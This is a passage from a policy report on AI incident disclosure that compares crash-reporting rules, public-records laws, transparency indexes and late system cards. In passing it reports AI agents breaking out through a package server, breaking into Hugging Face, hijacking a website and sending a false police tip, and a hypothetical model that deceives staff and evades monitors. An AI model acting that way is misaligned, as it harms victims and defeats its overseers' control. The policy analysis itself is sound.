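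NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets companies request confidentiality for only three fields on its reporting form: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description. The order declares that nothing else on the form is confidential business information. NHTSA withholds the information in those three fields until its chief counsel rules on the company's request.

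Losing those three fields makes it much harder to learn why a crash happened. Without the software version, a researcher can't tell whether an update fixed a fault. Without the description, she may know that a car hit a cyclist but not whether it failed to detect him or detected him and failed to brake. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, told NHTSA that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential.

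Even so, researchers can see which companies' vehicles were in reported crashes, where the crashes happened, and what the vehicles hit. They can look for clusters of similar crashes and ask the companies involved about them. No one will be able to do this for AI models using California's annual report.

Researchers can't use the federal crash data to work out which company is safest, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. If one company has 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million, the first has half the crash rate, but researchers would see only that it had five times as many crashes.

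The detection problem in the 40-event example also appears in the crash data. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars don't, simply because it hears about more of them. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia from federal investigators after a month. Ford collected data from its vehicles but hadn't designed the system to send information about crashes.

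Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies identify and report crashes whenever they have the technical ability. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from benefiting by not reading its own agents' logs.

Changes in reporting rules can also change the totals. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes with damage of $1,000 or less. A fall in the total after that date might reflect only the rule change rather than fewer crashes.

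California's disengagement reports, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles began publishing in 2016, included the mileage that the federal data lack. Companies testing automated vehicles on public roads had to list each time the system failed or safety required the test driver to take over. They also had to report the miles driven, so readers could calculate the average distance between disengagements.

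That figure was easy to misuse. A company that tested on quiet suburban streets would look better than one that tested in downtown San Francisco. Companies also had to judge for themselves whether safety had required the driver to take over, and a company that told its drivers to be cautious could score worse. The reports covered testing, so they didn't measure how a commercial robotaxi service performed.

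A reporting system for AI would need both a description of each incident and some measure of how much the models were used. Hours of agent activity might serve in place of miles. But an hour spent drafting emails is much less risky than an hour spent testing cyberattacks, so developers would have to report the hours by type of work.

The comparison with cars is imperfect because NHTSA justified publishing most of the form partly on the grounds that similar facts are widely available from police and crash databases. There is no police report when Heron deceives Tern's staff inside Tern's offices. A developer therefore has a stronger claim that publication would reveal something new, but the public also has fewer other ways to find out.

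### Should detail stay confidential?

Companies' main reasons for keeping the details of an incident from the public are trade secrets, security, the fear that publicity will discourage reporting, and pressure to race. A regulator could address at least some of these concerns by delaying publication, letting companies redact specific facts for stated reasons, or giving the full record to a small group of vetted readers.

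**Trade secrets.** An incident report can reveal how a company trains or tests its models. OpenAI's report disclosed that it had trained an internal model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, which might interest a competitor. Redaction protects such details fairly well. OpenAI withheld figures and passages of reasoning from the outside investigators' report, but the public still learned what the agents did and why. Redactions would be easier to police if the law followed NHTSA's approach and listed the few fields that can contain trade secrets. A company then couldn't claim trade secrecy to hide the date, the model's name or the harm done.

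A precise account of how Heron escaped could help a criminal or another model do the same. Delaying publication works well when someone can repair the flaw in the meantime. OpenAI told the maker of its package server about one vulnerability on 6 July, seven weeks before the technical report came out. Hugging Face published code from its own systems less than two weeks after disclosing the breach, so the delay need not be very long.

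Some information never becomes safe to publish, however. If a model gave someone instructions for making a nerve agent, those instructions will be just as dangerous in five years. A regulator should let the company redact them permanently and show them only to people who need them. Their danger doesn't justify hiding that the incident occurred.

A long delay can also hurt other developers. Agents escaped through OpenAI's package server in May and again in July, using a different flaw each time. A warning in May that agents were trying to break out through such servers could have helped a rival with a similar setup, well before it needed the technical details. It would therefore make sense to publish the general lesson quickly and the technical details later.

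The concern that publicity discourages reporting influenced how Wijk and colleagues approached their drafting. It is strongest for voluntary reports, because a company that expects bad publicity can choose not to report. It is weaker when the law requires a report, but a developer still decides how hard to look for incidents and whether a doubtful case meets the definition. Publicity gives it a reason to make those decisions in ways that avoid a report.

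A law can keep the people who report anonymous while still naming the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, separate from what happens after a report. Tern's engineer may need a promise of anonymity to admit that she ignored an alarm, but Tern doesn't need one if it has a legal duty to report. The public account could name the company and the model and leave out the engineer.

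**Pressure to race.** If Tern discloses that Heron evaded its monitors, rivals may conclude that Tern is ahead and cut corners to catch up, though the evidence for this is thin and an account of a serious failure might equally make them more careful. Delaying disclosure by a few months would reduce the risk, since a model's abilities are less surprising once the company has released it or others have caught up. The risk is a reason to withhold capability figures, but it hardly justifies withholding how long Tern took to respond to an alarm.

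Vetted access addresses more of these concerns than delay or redaction alone, because vetted readers can see secrets without publishing them. The Hugging Face investigation tested this approach. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted logs with the investigators, and the public got a much better account than OpenAI's report alone would have given. The Decoder reports that shortly before that investigation began, METR had called for a regular process in which companies log such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

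That test's main weakness was that OpenAI chose the readers, the dates and the limits. A law could let a public body choose the investigators and let the investigators choose their questions. The company could still request redactions, but an official would decide on them, as NHTSA's chief counsel does for crash reports. The investigators would need access to the company's records, because California's four-item form would give them almost nothing to investigate.

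## What can public-records requests obtain?

California's Public Records Act generally requires agencies to make public records promptly available to any person, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *AB 748* (2018), a bill on police recordings. A reader can therefore request the documents behind the state's yearly totals, but the frontier AI laws exempt most developer filings from disclosure. Requests are more useful for finding out what officials do with the filings and how governments themselves use AI.

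### How a request works

Suppose a reporter wants to know how California supervises Tern. She writes to the Office of Emergency Services and describes the records she wants, such as "all correspondence with Tern about Heron since 1 February". She doesn't have to give a reason. The office has ten days to decide whether it holds anything it can release, and may take another 14 days in unusual circumstances. That deadline applies only to the decision, so the documents can arrive much later. Staff search their files, black out what the law exempts, and send the rest. If the office refuses, it must name the exemption it relies on, and she can ask a court to overrule it.

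A requester has to word the request carefully, because an agency must hand over existing documents but doesn't have to answer questions. The agency could decline to answer "How many incidents has the developer reported?" but would have to provide "the log of incident reports received since January" if it keeps one.

Public-records requests are also limited to what a public body holds. They cannot obtain the unredacted text of Tern's transparency report, Heron's logs, or the full risk assessments behind Tern's quarterly summaries, because these stay in company files.

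Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, a developer sends the state a redacted copy of its audit report, and officials who ask to see the report also get it with redactions. The state may therefore never hold the full version, and if it does, the bill exempts that version from public-records requests.

In Europe, the AI Office can ask developers for the technical documentation that the AI Act makes them draw up, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU AI Act’s disclosure requirements and legal privilege*. The public can't get a document from the office until the office asks for it.

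An agency can also be wrong about which records it holds. A New York Times journalist asked the European Commission for text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, and the Commission replied that it didn't hold them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in May 2025 because the Commission hadn't credibly explained why the messages couldn't be found. The judgment appears in the Commission's *Report on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), its annual account of how it handles requests.

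### What SB 53 exempts

California's *SB 53* exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees under the bill's whistleblower chapter.

The exemption covers each report as a whole. Normally, an agency that finds a trade secret in a document must remove it and release the rest. Here the office can withhold everything, including the date of the incident and the name of the company. The exemption also has no end date in the codified text on Counsel Stack, so a report from 2026 will still be exempt in 2046 unless the Legislature changes the law.

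California's constitution requires legislators to justify any such limit on public access. They justified this one in SB 53 by saying that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but it doesn't explain why the whole document should stay secret forever. The concern about compromising a response fades once the response is over. Trade secrets aren't part of the justification, although they appear elsewhere in the act.

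California's AB 748 sets a narrower rule for police recordings. Police can withhold a recording of a critical incident, such as a shooting, for 45 days if its release would interfere with an investigation, with extensions in some cases. A similar rule could limit how long AI incident reports stay secret.

Even the incident reports that reach the Legislature may have redactions to protect what companies describe as trade secrets, according to CalMatters.

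### What a request might still get in California

The three exemptions cover reports. A regulator's files also contain letters, forms, budgets and memos, and SB 53 doesn't mention these.

| Record | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|
| Tern's letter setting its schedule for internal-use summaries | Whether Tern files every three months or once a year |
| Tern's declaration that it will follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's | Which rules Tern must obey |
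| Forms, instructions and staff guidance | How officials interpret vague phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Budgets and staffing plans | How many people review the reports, and whether any of them have technical training |
| Emails between the office and Tern | Whether officials asked any questions after reading a report |
| The office's own memos | Why officials decided that an incident did or didn't qualify |

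Large developers set their own schedules by writing to the office. Those letters are probably the best target for a public-records request, because the public has no other way to find out what schedules the developers chose. The letters contain no risk assessments, so the exemption for assessments shouldn't cover them.

Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the governor's expert report, told CalMatters that SB 53's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get. Budgets would show those resources, and a staffing plan would show how many analysts the state has assigned to read the filings.

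The last two rows are less certain. An email that quotes Tern's incident report would probably arrive with the quotation blacked out, and California agencies can often withhold drafts and internal deliberations. A request could still help examine how the state handled the Hugging Face breach. Officials concluded that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, so any memo explaining that conclusion is the office's own work rather than a developer's report. The office might resist releasing it, but couldn't simply cite SB 53's exemption.

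There are two gaps that the Legislature may not have intended. The first concerns the urgent 24-hour warnings, which a developer might send to a county sheriff or a public safety agency. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services from disclosure, so a warning sent only to someone else may not be exempt. Police investigation records have their own exemption, so a warning to a fire department is easier to obtain than one to the police.

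The other gap affects companies that volunteer information. Suppose Tern tells the state about the August break-in, which doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. A reporter could argue that Tern's account isn't "a report of a critical safety incident", so the office must treat it like any other letter. Because of that risk, Tern's lawyers might advise the company to say nothing. If California extends reporting to near misses, it will have to decide how much of those reports the public can obtain.

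### New York and Illinois

Both states adopted versions of California's exemption, though they cover different documents.

| Document | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Exempt | Exempt, including copies passed to other agencies | Exempt |
| Internal-use summaries | Exempt | Exempt, but with a doubtful cross-reference | Exempt |
| Employees' reports | Exempt | The act creates no such report | Exempt, but with a doubtful cross-reference |
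| Unredacted audits and auditors' working papers | No audits | No audits | Exempt if the state holds them |
| Developers' disclosure statements | No such statement | Not on the list of exemptions | Not on the list of exemptions |

New York's cross-reference looks like a copying error. In the New York State Senate's text, the exemption covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, which deals with frameworks and transparency reports, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A requester could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt. A court would probably reject this argument, because the act also tells the office to let companies submit the summaries "confidentially" and because the legislature's intent is fairly clear.

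Illinois's engrossed bill has a similar drafting error. It exempts employee reports made under section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in section 20. Section 30 is a general clause about companies' other legal duties.

The disclosure statements are a more promising target, because they name the main owners of privately held developers. Neither New York's act nor Illinois's requires the state to publish the ownership information, but neither lists the statements among its exempt documents. A request to New York State might be the simplest way to find out whether a foreign fund owns 8% of Tern. Tern could still object under a state's general exemptions for trade secrets or personal privacy.

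Illinois's general policy would also favor the requester. The General Assembly directs that public records "shall be made available upon request" unless a refusal serves the purpose of a specific exemption.

Illinois's list exempts auditors' notes and "derivative documents" by name, alongside the audit report itself. California's exemption for incident reports has no such wording, which modestly supports the view that an official's notes about a report aren't automatically exempt there. This argument is only by analogy, since California courts don't have to follow another state's drafting.

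The states also differ on what happens if a developer follows a federal reporting standard. New York requires the developer to send its new office a copy of each federal incident report. California allows a standard under which the state receives nothing, so a public-records request there could produce no reports.

### Access to documents in the European Union

EU citizens and residents can request documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001. The right covers documents the Commission wrote and documents it received from companies and others. In principle, that includes a developer's Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office holds.

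Several rules would make that report hard to get. The regulation lets the Commission withhold documents to protect commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest favors release. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The European Union's *Article 75, EU AI Act* (2024) applies the same duty when the AI Office passes information about a model to a national authority.

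The Commission may not have to examine the report line by line. EU courts let it presume that whole categories of files are confidential, including those on mergers, state aid and competition cases (EU Law Analysis, 2025). These presumptions are legally problematic, according to the blog, partly because they replace the examination of each document. AI Act proceedings can also end in a fine for a company, so the Commission has an obvious argument for extending the presumption to them.

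The European Commission won't always succeed in withholding documents under a general presumption of non-disclosure. In 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission's reliance on this presumption was maladministration in one case.

A regulation on how the Commission investigates general-purpose models entered into force on 10 August 2026. It covers "access to the file" and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In EU proceedings, access to the file is normally the right of a company under investigation to see the evidence against it, rather than a public right.

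The European Commission reports that it received 6,434 public-records requests on all subjects in 2025. The department that contains the AI Office received 5.6% of them, or about 360. The Commission as a whole released 28.5% of the requested documents in full and 48.7% in part, and refused access to the other 22.8%.

Personal data accounted for 54.6% of the exceptions officials applied when redacting documents, and commercial interests for 13.9%. A typical partly released document might therefore be readable apart from some names. A report on an AI model would probably be redacted much more heavily, because so much of it describes a company's technology.

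Appealing is often worthwhile. People asked the Commission to review its first answer 697 times in 2025, and the reviews widened access to about two-thirds of the documents involved. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so this rate may not apply to refusals in general.

### Two requests about the EU's AI rules

On 5 December 2025, researcher Mateus Carvalho asked the AI Office for records on how it had drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. He wanted to know which experts and organizations took part, what they had submitted on systemic risk, and what two consulting firms had done to support the drafting. His correspondence is on AsktheEU, a website where people can publicly file records requests with EU institutions.

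The Commission registered Carvalho's request on 8 December and set a deadline of 8 January. On 8 January it extended the deadline to 29 January, the longest extension the regulation allows. It missed that deadline and said a reply was "about to come". The reply came on 10 February, by his count about 39 working days after the request, and asked him to explain his objective and narrow his request to 15 documents.

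He answered that the limit of 15 had no basis in EU legislation or case law. The records he now listed came to about 1,440 documents, including nearly 1,000 feedback forms on drafts of the code. He offered to leave out many of the contributions that weren't about safety and security. The Commission then sent three more messages with 17 attachments in all. An attachment can be a cover letter or a bundle of a hundred forms, so the number doesn't show how much he received.

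Both sides had a point. Checking 1,440 documents for names and trade secrets would take officials weeks. But someone studying whose advice shaped the code can't learn much from 15 of them, especially if officials help choose them.

An earlier request produced a presentation on how the AI Act fits with other laws, which the AI Office had given to a working group of two parliamentary committees. The Commission extended its deadline for that request too, to 24 October 2025, according to AsktheEU's *AI Act presentation* (2025).

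Both requests were about how officials make and explain the rules, not about a developer's filing on a particular model. They show that requests can obtain some information about the regulator, though slowly. They don't show how strictly the Commission would protect a model report.

### Federal records after *Argus Leader*

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to federal agencies, including NIST, NSA and CISA, which published the voluntary guidance on AI incidents. If Tern sends one of them an account of Heron's behavior, a member of the public can request it. Tern's main protection would be Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from someone else.

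The Supreme Court made that exemption much broader in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in from food stamps. For decades, lower courts had let the government withhold such figures only if their release was likely to cause "substantial competitive harm". The newspaper won at trial because the stores couldn't show that much harm.

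The Supreme Court rejected the test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

This makes the decision easier in Tern's case. An official asks whether Tern keeps Heron's test results private and whether her agency promised to do the same. She no longer has to work out whether a rival could use the results to take Tern's customers. An agency that wants companies to report voluntarily will usually promise to keep the results private.

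The exemption still has limits. Tern can't call a result confidential after publishing it in a system card. The information must also be commercial or financial, and a requester could argue that the date on which Heron attacked a hospital is neither. A 2016 amendment to FOIA bars agencies from withholding information unless they reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Judges disagree about how much of the old test the amendment restores.

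Under a 1987 executive order, an agency considering whether to release a company's confidential business information generally has to notify the company and consider its objections. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, it must tell the company in advance, and the company can try to block the release by filing what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit.

Agencies are supposed to answer public-records requests within 20 working days, but together they had more than 200,000 overdue requests at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Justice Department's yearly figures.

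California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may also pass incident reports to the federal government, and California's public-records exemption doesn't control what a federal agency does with its copy. A requester could therefore use FOIA to seek a report that California refused to release. The request would probably fail under Exemption 4, because Cal OES describes its portal as a way to submit reports "confidentially", which looks like an assurance of privacy.

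### Governments as users of frontier models

Records requests can obtain the most when the government itself uses the model. An agency that buys access to Heron will have a contract, rules for staff use, and perhaps a risk assessment in its files. Exemption 4 protects only information from outside the government, so it covers an agency's own risk assessment only where the assessment repeats company secrets.

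The frontier AI laws are especially weak on federal government use. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", as do the definitions in the New York and Illinois laws. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Readers therefore can't expect Tern's transparency report to tell them how a federal department uses Heron.

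She could ask the department for the contract, any limits on how staff may use Heron, the results of the department's own tests, and its risk assessment. Comparing them could show that officials bought the model before testing it, or that they asked for a safeguard and never received it. The department could still withhold classified material and some internal advice.

To ask for these records, she has to know that the department uses Heron. An executive order from December 2020 required most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year and, where practicable, to publish the lists. These inventories are a good index for requesters. An entry for "document summarization" reveals little by itself, but it names a project and an office that must have records about it.

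The inventories have been unreliable. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of the 20 it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate information. That audit came before most government use of frontier models, so it is weak evidence about the quality of today's inventories. A more lasting problem is that the order doesn't cover AI in defense and national security systems, where a mistake by a frontier model could do the most damage.

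California law requires the Department of Technology to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Because the inventory includes proposed systems, a reader could in theory ask about a system before an agency commits to it. But a frontier model that only drafts memos may not count as a high-risk decision system, however powerful it is.

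### Requests compared with mandatory publication

Requesters can ask questions that lawmakers did not anticipate. No state's transparency report has a field for why officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, and no regulator is likely to add one. Requests can also expose a regulator's own conduct. If the Office of Emergency Services received a report from Tern and left it unread for four months, a request for the office's emails might reveal the delay, which would not appear in Tern's publications.

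Public-records requests are a poor way to compare companies. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often five large developers assess the risks of their internal models. She could request each company's schedule letter in California, then try New York and Illinois. One office might release all five letters, another might black out the schedules, and a third might still be searching a year later. She would also have to file new requests whenever a company changed its schedule.

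With mandatory publication, each company would post its schedule in the same format, and everyone could read it on the same day. The companies, which already have the information, would do the work instead of officials who have to search for it. The disadvantage is that readers would get only what the template requires, in words the company chose.

Public-records requests and published disclosures work best together. If Tern's published framework promises an outside review of its monitoring every six months, a reporter knows exactly what to ask the state about. Requests can also show what the next reporting template should include. If reporters keep asking for schedule letters and officials keep releasing them, the state might as well post them.

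The Commission already publishes some documents without waiting for a request. Its rules of procedure list categories of documents that must be directly accessible to the public, and it added 11,274 documents to its main register in 2025. California's office could likewise post its forms, guidance, staffing figures and schedule letters without releasing any exempt reports. Reporters could then save their requests for the emails and memos that an office wouldn't choose to post.

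## How well has voluntary posting worked?

Much of what the public knows about frontier models comes from documents that companies published voluntarily, such as system cards, safety frameworks and accounts of incidents. Their quality varies widely. Some companies post far more than any law requires, while others have released a major model and published nothing about its risks for weeks.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

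Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored developers on what they make public. They wanted to see whether the industry was becoming more open and, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), to encourage companies to share more.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores each company out of 100, with one point for every question on which it discloses enough. Of the 100 questions, 34 are about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model and its release, and 36 are about its use and the company's policies after release.

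The points are for disclosure, not good behavior. Tern could earn a point for publishing the level of risk it considers unacceptable, even if that level were reckless.

The researchers ask companies to submit their own answers. When an important company declines, they search its public documents themselves, and in 2025 they used an AI agent to help. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, so a company that puts effort into the process tends to score higher.

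| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. A journal published the same paper in 2026, so a citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the same edition.

The rise in 2024 shows that asking companies for information can lead them to disclose more. Companies submitted their own reports for the first time that year, and each published new information on about 17 questions on average.

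### Why the average fell

The average then dropped 17 points, from 58 to 40.69, mostly because the researchers changed which companies they scored.

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Index. Wan and colleagues give the change in score for eight of them. The ninth, AI21 Labs, fell by less than 10 points, according to the Index's results page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). These figures are enough to estimate how the nine did as a group.

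| Group | Average |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine scored in both years, in 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

About 3 points of the fall came from losing five companies that had scored above average. Another 8 or 9 came from adding four low scorers: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Only 5 or 6 points, about a third of the total, came from companies that were scored in both years.

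Even this smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the questions. Only nine of the 100 were unchanged, and 55 were new. Some questions became harder. In 2024, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Stanford University (2025) includes a caution about the new criteria in its summary of the scores.

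Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to write them in 2025. Reports by the companies scored about twice as high as reports by the researchers, partly because employees know facts that outsiders can't find. Anthropic's five-point fall might therefore not mean it became more secretive.

Some companies, though, stopped disclosing information they had shared before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 that listed the kinds of behavior it restricted, but published none on Llama 4. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

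Other companies' scores rose. IBM went from 64 to 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, went from 56 to 72. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's openness depends mostly on how much it cares about being open, since industry-wide pressure would not explain such different scores.

IBM's success is weak evidence about frontier models. IBM estimates that it spent about $10 million on a model in the family it submitted, which is almost certainly too little to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The state laws are much more likely to cover Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35), Meta (31) and xAI (14), which averaged only 33.

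### What companies leave out

Companies disclose the most about things that customers need or that protect the company legally. They averaged 75% on advice and tools for making products safer, and 69% on both the release process and acceptable use policies. They did worst on the properties of their training data, at 15%.

The companies also scored badly on questions about what happens after release, averaging 25% on usage data and 29% on impact. The usage questions cover how much people use a model, where, and for what. The impact questions include how many people use the products built on it and which businesses and governments are its biggest customers. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic published an analysis of a million consumer conversations, which gives outsiders some idea of what people use its models for.

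IBM and Writer scored well on both subjects, but the scoring rules may have helped them. A company can earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming who does. Both companies say they lack detailed data on how their customers use the models.

Voluntary posting has left a gap in usage figures, and the frontier AI laws don't require them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the 13 companies also share little or nothing about the environmental or societal impact of their models.

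Companies also disclose less about their models' safety than about their abilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of risk tests when they released their models. A company can advertise a high score in mathematics, but a worrying result on biological weapons might scare off customers or help someone sue.

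Even the published test results can mislead. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the questions may score highly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Grades for the safety frameworks

The Index covers many subjects but has little on how a company would handle a catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined that question in detail by grading the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one.

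The 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them, what it does about them, and who is in charge. A firm promise, such as "we will pause training", scores higher than a vague one, such as "we may consider pausing training".

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so the companies could do much better without inventing anything.

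The companies scored from 0% to 77% on how openly they promised to share test results. Anthropic scored highest because it promised to publish summaries and to share results with governments and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% for aiming to tell governments about seriously dangerous models, but it did not promise to publish its test results.

All 12 companies scored zero on the criterion of promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company can therefore invite outsiders to test its model and keep an embarrassing result private without breaking its framework.

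SaferAI, which produced the grades, had helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score. Anthropic has since replaced the version they graded, so its 34% score doesn't apply to its current framework.

The bigger limitation is that the grades measure what companies promised, and a company can break a promise.

### Late and missing system cards

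xAI did this in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a system card. Its draft framework had committed it to sharing test results. The card came out in late August, about six weeks after the model.

That draft had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks, and that xAI removed those limits from the final framework it published in August. Readers who had only the final version wouldn't have known that the model had exceeded limits in the draft.

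A few months earlier, Google had been late in publishing a system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out about three weeks after the model's release in late March 2025. The company called the first version experimental, but customers were already using it.

Google and xAI had both improved by November 2025, when they published model cards alongside Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. A company might still try to avoid this requirement by labeling a model "experimental", because the law doesn't count access that is mainly for testing or developing a model as deployment. That argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

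Google DeepMind and xAI still differ in how they explain changes to their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Google DeepMind published a list of changes with its latest revision, the most complete of the eight written explanations in the study. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 significant changes, 24 of which weakened, moved or removed a commitment. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change, so xAI may have owed the public one if it relies on this framework under that law.

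### The case for voluntary posting

Before SB 53 took effect, the best voluntary documents already contained information that the law doesn't require. The law only requires a company to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but five companies in the Index, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the outside parties they hired to test for risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM also published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

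A company that wants to be open can also act faster than a legislature. It can describe a new kind of failure that no lawmaker had thought of, or publish more when its models become more dangerous. It could even post its confidential filings. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could redact the sensitive parts of the quarterly summaries they already send to regulators and use the rest for public reports on internal deployment. They also think developers have little to gain by lying in such reports, because a written record can embarrass them when the truth comes out.

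This is a better argument against false statements than against silence. If Tern claims that Heron has never escaped from a test, a leaked log could prove the company wrong. The log couldn't do that if Tern had published nothing.

The incidents of 2026 are probably the strongest evidence for voluntary posting. OpenAI and Anthropic published or reported details of several events that California's law didn't cover, and the public would know far less about AI agents without those disclosures. But a company deserves less credit for disclosing an incident that someone else has already found.

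### Who found the incidents first?

Four of the better-known cases give a mixed answer.

| What the agents did | Developer | How the developer's role came out |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI identified its agents five days later |
| Hijacked a German website | OpenAI | Reuters reported the connection |
| Filed 20 visa applications | Anthropic | Anthropic told the government |
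| Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Anthropic told the police |

A victim was the first to disclose one of the four cases, and the press was the first to report another. In the other two, the company came forward on its own. Outside evaluators were not the first to disclose any of the four, though they later added a great deal to what the public knew about the Hugging Face breach.

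Anthropic's two reports are good evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. As far as is publicly known, neither the State Department nor the police had traced the messages to the company, so it could have kept quiet. But neither incident caused much damage, so these cases don't show what a company would do if disclosure could cost it billions of dollars.

OpenAI's record is harder to judge. In its August report, it revealed several earlier escapes that it didn't have to disclose. But it published that report only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. If the agents had been caught at the last moment, OpenAI might not have described the warnings it had missed.

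Four cases are also too few to calculate a meaningful rate. California's attorney general has referred to 80 known incidents. Even a complete list of those would leave out the incidents that companies noticed and successfully hid, so it would make companies look more forthcoming than they are.

### Did the documents change after SB 53?

When California's legislators passed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, they declared that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, reproduces this finding.

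Companies did write new frameworks. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and part of it follows SB 53's wording almost exactly. OpenAI published a combined framework in May 2026. The law almost certainly had something to do with this. But a company can satisfy a law with a new document that gives readers little new information.

Zhu's study offers a way to test whether companies tell readers what they changed when they revise a framework. Suppose a company promises to test its model every three months, then changes this to every six. If it writes "we now test every six months" in its revision note, it has identified the change. If it writes "we have updated our testing schedule", readers know where to look but not that the company has weakened its promise. If it doesn't mention testing, readers can't learn about the change from the note.

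Zhu compared old and new frameworks promise by promise. Across eight revisions that came with a written explanation, the companies made 392 significant changes. They left 30% out of their explanations and described another 34% as vaguely as in Tern's second note. They were also less open about changes that weakened a promise, failing to fully identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

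Anthropic goes further than its rivals by publishing marked-up copies that show every edit. It has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 significant changes. Because posting is voluntary, a company can leave out the copies that would help readers most.

Companies failed to fully identify 60% of significant changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five revisions afterwards. This comparison can't support the conclusion that the law did nothing or made matters worse, and Zhu doesn't claim that it does.

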